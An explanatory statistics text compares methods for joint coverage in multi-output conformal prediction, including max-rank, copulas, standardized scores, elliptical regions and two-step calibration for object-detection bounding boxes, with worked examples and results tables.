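Another approach keeps only the largest of each calibration example's m scores and uses the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these as the threshold for every output. The sets for a new example all contain their true values exactly when its largest score is at or below the threshold, so the usual rank argument and its bounds apply to joint coverage. Nine calibration examples are enough for a finite threshold at 90% joint coverage, however many outputs there are. If the outputs tend to miss together, the threshold is lower, and the method doesn't need to model the dependence.

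The drawback, as with pooled scores, is that every output gets the same numerical threshold, whatever its units. If cost in dollars usually has the largest score, joint coverage is still 90%, but nearly all misses are in the cost, and the length-of-stay interval is hundreds of days wide.

This simple rule works well when the outputs have the same units and similar errors. In a simulation with ten equally noisy outputs, *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* found that the rule gave smaller boxes than the paper's own, more elaborate method. The rule also did best on a data set of student grades.

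### Max-rank

Timans and colleagues solve the problem of units by taking the largest rank instead of the largest score. Their method, max-rank, has four steps.

1. For each output, rank the n calibration scores from 1 (lowest) to n (highest).
2. For each calibration example, keep the largest of its m ranks.
3. Find the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these n largest ranks, and call it r.
4. For each output, use its r-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.

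Consider nine calibration patients with CQR scores for length of stay and cost.

| Patient | Stay score (days) | Cost score ($) | Stay rank | Cost rank | Larger rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −700 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −0.9 | −900 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −0.6 | −500 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −0.4 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | −0.1 | −200 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 0.2 | −100 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| G | 0.5 | 700 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
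| H | 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| I | 2.4 | 3,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For 70% joint coverage, the position in step 3 is ⌈10 × 0.7⌉ = 7. The larger ranks in order are 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 9. The seventh is 8, so r = 8 and the thresholds are 0.9 days and $700. Bonferroni would calibrate each output at 85% and use the ninth scores, 2.4 days and $3,000. Separate 70% sets would use the seventh scores, 0.5 days and $400, but would guarantee only 40% joint coverage.

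Max-rank uses the same rank for every output, so all outputs have the same coverage on average. If the outputs always rank the examples in the same order, max-rank uses the same thresholds as separate sets. Ranks have no units, so max-rank can also combine CQR scores with RAPS scores.

### What max-rank guarantees

The finite-sample proof in *Max-Rank* shows that each output's coverage is at least 1 − α. The paper's claim about joint coverage rests on a separate argument that treats the calibration ranks as the true distribution, which is only approximately correct. The method ranks the calibration examples among themselves, but a new example is ranked among all n+1. Including the new example would raise some calibration ranks by one, so r can be one position too low.

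This can push joint coverage below the target. With nine calibration examples, two independent outputs and an 80% target, the position in step 3 is 8. If the same example has the highest score on both outputs, which happens with probability 1/9, r is 8. Otherwise r is 9. For each output, the new score is at or below the ninth-smallest calibration score with probability 0.9, and at or below the eighth-smallest with probability 0.8. Joint coverage is therefore 8/9 × 0.81 + 1/9 × 0.64 = 79.1%.

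The loss is at most (m−1)/(n+1) when there are no ties, whatever the dependence. Write k for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

1. Rank all n+1 examples together, and let t be the k-th smallest of their largest ranks. At least k examples have a largest rank of t or less.
2. Leaving out the new example lowers any other rank by at most one. A new example whose largest rank is below t is therefore always covered.
3. At most m examples have a largest rank of exactly t, because each output has only one example at rank t.
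4. If exactly k examples have a largest rank of t or less, leaving out any one of them keeps r at t or above, so all k are covered. If there are more than k, at least k + 1 − m are covered.
5. Each of the n+1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so joint coverage is at least (k + 1 − m)/(n+1).

With 1,000 calibration examples, the loss in coverage is at most 0.4 percentage points for five outputs, 0.9 for ten and 9.9 for 100. Timans and colleagues saw slight undercoverage in simulations with 1,000 examples and ten outputs. They suggest about 100 calibration examples per output when the outputs are uncorrelated, which keeps the loss below one percentage point by this bound.

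Using position r + 1 instead of r restores the exact guarantee, because the correct position is never higher than r + 1. In the nine-patient table this gives the same thresholds as Bonferroni, but with 1,000 patients the change is negligible. If r + 1 is greater than n, the thresholds are infinite.

Timans and colleagues compared the corrections on three data sets at a 90% target, using a random forest, absolute residuals and a fifth of the data for calibration. Each entry gives joint coverage and average interval width over 100 random splits.

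| Correction | Website traffic, 3 outputs | River flow, 8 outputs | Product prices, 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83%, 18.9 | 50%, 1.88 | 50%, 244 |
| Bonferroni | 95%, 46.7 | 92%, 7.18 | 96%, 794 |
| Gumbel copula | 90%, 30.2 | 91%, 6.55 | 94%, 698 |
| Empirical copula | 92%, 34.4 | 91%, 6.32 | 91%, 579 |
| Largest score | 91%, 53.8 | 90%, 6.76 | 90%, 582 |
| Max-rank | 91%, 32.3 | 90%, 6.08 | 90%, 564 |

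Without a correction, the intervals covered all 16 product prices half the time, compared with 19% if the prices had been independent. This dependence allowed max-rank to produce intervals 29% shorter than Bonferroni's. On the website data, the largest-score rule gave wider intervals than Bonferroni, as expected when outputs have different scales. The reported widths are averages over outputs in their original units, so outputs with large values affect the average most.

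### Copulas

A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. Given levels u₁ to uₘ, it returns the probability that every output's score is below its own uⱼ quantile. To get joint coverage, a user finds the smallest common level u at which the copula reaches 1 − α, then uses the u quantile of each output's scores as that output's threshold.

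A parametric copula models the dependence between outputs with a fixed formula. The Gumbel copula has one parameter, θ, and gives each of the m outputs a coverage level of (1 − α)^(1/m^(1/θ)). At θ = 1 the outputs are independent and this is the Šidák correction. With five outputs, a 90% target and θ = 2, each output needs 95.4% coverage instead of Bonferroni's 98%. Because one parameter describes the dependence between all the outputs, the formula can fit some pairs badly. Estimating θ from the calibration data also removes the finite-sample guarantee.

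The empirical copula avoids the formula by counting the share of calibration examples whose scores are all below their u quantiles. Max-rank does the same with the n+1 correction, so both have the weakness that comes from ranking calibration examples among themselves. The empirical copula was also slower in the experiments of Timans and colleagues, because it searches a grid of levels. On a task of locating objects in images, it took 62.6 seconds per trial, compared with 17.8 for the Gumbel copula and 2.95 for max-rank.

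### Standardized scores

Standardizing each output's score before taking the largest also removes the problem of units. Let μⱼ and σⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of output j's absolute residuals. An example's combined score is the largest value of (absolute residual − μⱼ)/σⱼ across its outputs, and a threshold q gives output j a margin of μⱼ + qσⱼ. If the absolute length-of-stay residuals have mean 1 day and standard deviation 0.8 days, and the absolute cost residuals have mean $800 and standard deviation $700, a threshold of 2 gives margins of 2.6 days and $2,200.

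Estimating μⱼ and σⱼ from the same calibration residuals that set the threshold breaks exchangeability, because an extreme calibration residual raises the mean and standard deviation used to standardize it. Among nine calibration residuals, for example, none can be more than 2.67 standard deviations above their mean, but a new residual can be any distance above it. This makes coverage too low in small samples, although the error shrinks as the calibration set grows.

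Splitting the calibration data solves this. One part is used to estimate μⱼ and σⱼ and the other to set the threshold, so the rank argument holds exactly. Point CHR, a related method proposed by Sampson and Chan in 2024, estimates an interval for each output on one part and rescales the intervals on the other. Splitting leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold.

*Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* avoids the split with a method called TSCP.

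1. Imagine computing μⱼ and σⱼ from all n+1 residuals, including the unknown one for the new example. This treats every example alike, so the standardized scores are exchangeable.
2. For each calibration example, find the highest score it could have for any possible value of the unknown residual. The ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these worst cases gives a valid box that is usually too large.
3. Divide that box into cells at the calibration residuals. Repeat the worst-case calculation within each cell, keep the part of the cell that passes, and return a box around all the parts that remain.

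A shortcut avoids checking every cell. The margins are the same for every new input, so the calculation runs only once. The proof shows that joint coverage is at least 1 − α when the examples are exchangeable and their residuals are non-negative and continuous, with finite variance. CQR scores can be negative, so a user has to set the negative ones to zero or, if the scores are bounded, shift them all up by a constant.

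The experiments used six data sets, with 200 random splits, 5% of the data for calibration and a 90% coverage target. The table gives joint coverage and the volume of the box relative to that of the TSCP box.

| Data set (outputs, calibration examples) | Largest raw score | Empirical copula | Point CHR | TSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock portfolios (6, 15) | 94.0%, 32 | 72.7%, 0.005 | 100%, infinite | 95.6%, 1 |
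| River flow (8, 384) | 90.0%, 7.6 | 89.3%, 0.10 | 90.1%, 0.13 | 90.1%, 1 |
| Product prices, one day (16, 490) | 90.0%, 1.8 | 89.3%, 0.72 | 90.5%, 1.9 | 90.1%, 1 |
| Product prices, 20 days (16, 448) | 90.1%, 1.8 | 89.2%, 0.77 | 90.2%, 2.0 | 90.1%, 1 |
| Building energy (2, 38) | 91.7%, 2.3 | 88.6%, 0.78 | 89.9%, 1.3 | 92.2%, 1 |
| Student grades (3, 32) | 90.4%, 0.76 | 86.1%, 0.55 | 93.9%, 3.5 | 91.2%, 1 |

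The copula's coverage fell to 72.7% with 15 calibration examples and six outputs. With several hundred examples, its coverage was less than a percentage point below the target, and its boxes were smaller than TSCP's. Point CHR returned infinite boxes on the stock data because splitting 15 examples leaves fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold.

When there are many outputs, boxes can differ greatly in volume even when their side lengths are similar. For the 16 product prices, the largest-score boxes had 1.8 times the volume of TSCP's, but their sides were only about 4% longer on average. On the stock data, which has six outputs, a 32-fold difference in volume corresponds to sides about 80% longer on average.

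Standardization helps match the width of each outcome's interval to the size of its errors. For one building in the building data, the largest-score rule gave both outcomes an interval of width 7.24, while TSCP gave widths of 2.08 and 9.45.

TSCP's average volume on river flow was about eight times that of Point CHR, probably because a few extreme residuals inflated the means and standard deviations. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* addresses this by dividing each output's residual by a quantile of its calibration residuals, such as the 90% point, which stays the same even if the largest residual grows a hundredfold. The new example's own residual can only move this quantile between two neighbouring calibration residuals, which lets the method keep an exact joint guarantee without a split.

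The exact region it produces is not a box. The paper also gives an outer box and, for m outputs, a "staircase" of at most 2ᵐ boxes. Both contain the exact region, so its guarantee also holds for them. A smaller inner box has no guarantee. Across 29 data sets, the staircase had valid joint coverage and a volume competitive with earlier methods, and its advantage grew with the number of outputs. With ten outputs, the staircase can consist of 1,024 boxes, which is hard to show to a user.

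### Regions that are not boxes

A box contains every combination of the values in its intervals, including unlikely ones. For the two predicted energies in the previous section, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest square with 90% joint coverage extends 1.80 on either side of each prediction and has an area of 12.9, compared with 15.4 for Bonferroni. An ellipse that follows the correlation has the same coverage and an area of 6.3.

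To calibrate an ellipse, the user replaces the largest score with √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), where e is the vector of errors and Σ is an estimate of their covariance matrix. If Σ comes from data outside the calibration set, the score is a fixed function and the rank argument gives an exact joint guarantee. A poor estimate of Σ only makes the region larger than necessary.

The ellipse limits the error in the difference between the two energies to 0.96, compared with 3.60 for the square. But its margin for each energy alone is wider, 2.15 instead of 1.80, because the ellipse extends farther than the square along each axis.

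Other methods estimate the full distribution of the outputs and keep the combinations with the highest density. The resulting regions can follow curved or multi-peaked patterns and can pair a numeric output with a categorical one, like the joint sets for event times and types in the previous section. These methods need a trained density model in addition to the predictor. In 2025, Dheur and others compared nine multi-output methods in a common framework, most of which return regions that are not boxes.

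### A class label and a bounding box

An object detector gives each object in an image a class label and a bounding box, defined by its four edges. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) calibrated the edges separately for each class, such as cars or pedestrians, to get a guarantee for every class. Because the true class of a new object is unknown, the method first builds a label set and then uses it to choose the edge thresholds.

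1. For each class, calibrate the four edges so that all of them are covered with probability at least 1 − α_box.
2. For a new object, build a set of labels with coverage 1 − α_class.
3. For each edge, use the widest threshold among the labels in the set.

Suppose the left-edge thresholds are 5 pixels for pedestrians, 8 for cars and 20 for trucks. An object with the label set {car, truck} gets a margin of 20 pixels, and one with the set {car} gets 8, so smaller label sets tend to give tighter boxes.

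When the label set contains the true class, the margins are at least as wide as that class requires. The method can therefore fail only if the label set misses the true class or the edge errors exceed the thresholds for that class. Timans and colleagues argue that joint coverage is at least (1 − α_class)(1 − α_box) because two separate conformal procedures are conditionally independent. Separate procedures need not be independent, however, since a distant or half-hidden object can be hard both to classify and to locate. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that success in classification and success in localization are not negatively correlated. This weaker assumption is enough for the product bound, and a positive correlation raises the actual coverage above it.

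The Bonferroni bound adds the error rates, giving joint coverage of at least 1 − α_class − α_box with no assumption about dependence. With α_class = 0.01 and α_box = 0.1, it guarantees 89%, while the product bound, which assumes independence, guarantees 89.1%. The difference is always α_class × α_box, so assuming independence gains very little.

The choice of label set matters more. Timans and colleagues used a separate LAC threshold for each class instead of RAPS, because a single threshold could undercover one class's labels and therefore its boxes. Ries and colleagues used RAPS to keep the label sets small, but a single RAPS threshold guarantees only marginal label coverage. Their combined guarantee therefore holds on average over all objects, although their formula states it for each class.

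Timans and colleagues tested the method on three collections of photographs, with coverage targets of 99% for labels and 90% for boxes. The method met both targets, and its label sets contained at most four labels on average. Using only the top label gave too little label coverage, while using every possible label gave very wide box intervals.

They also compared three scores for the edges. The figures below are for BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, with a Bonferroni correction across the four edges. Overall coverage was 91% for all three.

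| Score for the edges | Average width (pixels) | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals | 51.5 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| CQR | 51.8 | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Residuals scaled by disagreement among five detectors | 63.7 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |

CQR did little to correct the undercoverage of large objects. On this collection, Bonferroni's coverage was only slightly above the target, but on the other two it was 92% to 94%, which suggests that misses on different edges tend to occur together. The paper reports substantially narrower intervals with max-rank.

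These guarantees cover only objects whose predicted box overlaps the true box enough to match it. A pedestrian the detector misses does not count as a failure. The method also treats each object as a separate example, although objects in the same image share lighting and weather.

### The 2026 driving study

Ries and colleagues used three driving data sets, KITTI (1,589 detected objects), BDD (37,189) and CODA (4,931). The detector they used on CODA was trained on BDD, so that experiment also tested the effect of a shift in the data. They split the objects at random 100 times, each time using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing.

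They first calibrated each edge at 90% without a joint correction, which guaranteed only 60% coverage for the whole box. Measured box coverage was 69% to 75%, depending on the data set and the score. It would have been 65.6% if the edges had missed independently, so the misses overlapped a little. Assuming each edge missed 10% of the time, boxes with at least one miss had 1.3 to 1.6 misses on average. A 90% guarantee for the box requires calibrating each edge at 97.5% or using a method such as max-rank that takes advantage of the overlap.

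The two-step method ran only on KITTI, because the label sets would have been too large on the other data sets. At a 99% target, APS sets averaged 3.46 labels and RAPS sets 1.77 when empty sets were not allowed. The classifier was more than 99% accurate, so the top label alone would have met the target. The RAPS sets were probably larger than necessary because the prediction step always adds the label that crosses the threshold and the penalty was not tuned.

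The table compares box coverage and overlap for thresholds that ignore the class and for the two-step method, with each edge at 90%. Overlap is the area shared by the true box and the outer edge of the interval, divided by the area they cover together. The scaled version multiplies each margin by the detector's estimate of its error.

| Thresholds | Plain residuals: coverage, overlap | Scaled residuals: coverage, overlap |
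|---|---|---|
| Same for all classes | 75%, 75.0% | 72%, 80.4% |
| Two-step, widest in label set | 77%, 68.5% | 76%, 76.7% |

The two-step method's product bound is 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4%, far below the measured 76% to 77%. Most of the gap comes from the uncorrected edges, not the label step.

The two-step method also made the boxes looser. A simpler alternative is to ignore the class when calibrating the edges and apply Bonferroni to all five outputs, with the label set and each edge at 98%. This guarantees 90% joint coverage on average over all objects, without assuming anything about how the outputs depend on each other or having to use the widest threshold. The extra width of the two-step method is justified only if the guarantee must hold for each class separately, in which case the label set must also be calibrated for each class.

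### Choosing a method

For a few outputs of different kinds, such as the hospital's three numbers and two labels, max-rank with the threshold one position higher is a good default. With 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, Bonferroni uses the 981st smallest score for every output. The adjusted max-rank uses the 982nd at worst, however the outputs depend on each other, and the 902nd if they all rank the patients in the same order. It therefore loses almost nothing compared with Bonferroni when the outputs are unrelated.

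Bonferroni is preferable when the outputs have different calibration sets, because max-rank needs every label for the same example. Bonferroni also lets the user give some outputs more of the error rate than others, and the guarantee can be checked by adding up the shares. Šidák is rarely worth its extra assumption.

With many outputs and few calibration examples, ranks contain too little information. For six outputs at 90% coverage, Bonferroni needs 59 examples to give finite boxes, while TSCP gave them with 15. TSCP suits numeric outputs without extreme residuals, and the scaling-score method is better when there are extreme residuals. If labelled data outside the calibration set are available, such as the tuning data for RAPS, a user can estimate each output's typical score from them, divide the calibration and test scores by it, and apply the largest-score rule. This keeps the exact guarantee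 and is much simpler than TSCP or the scaling-score method. The largest raw score is enough when all outputs have the same units and similar errors.

Copulas are reasonable when the calibration set is large and approximate coverage is acceptable. An elliptical or density-based region makes sense when a program rather than a person uses the result, or when the decision depends on a combination of strongly correlated outputs.
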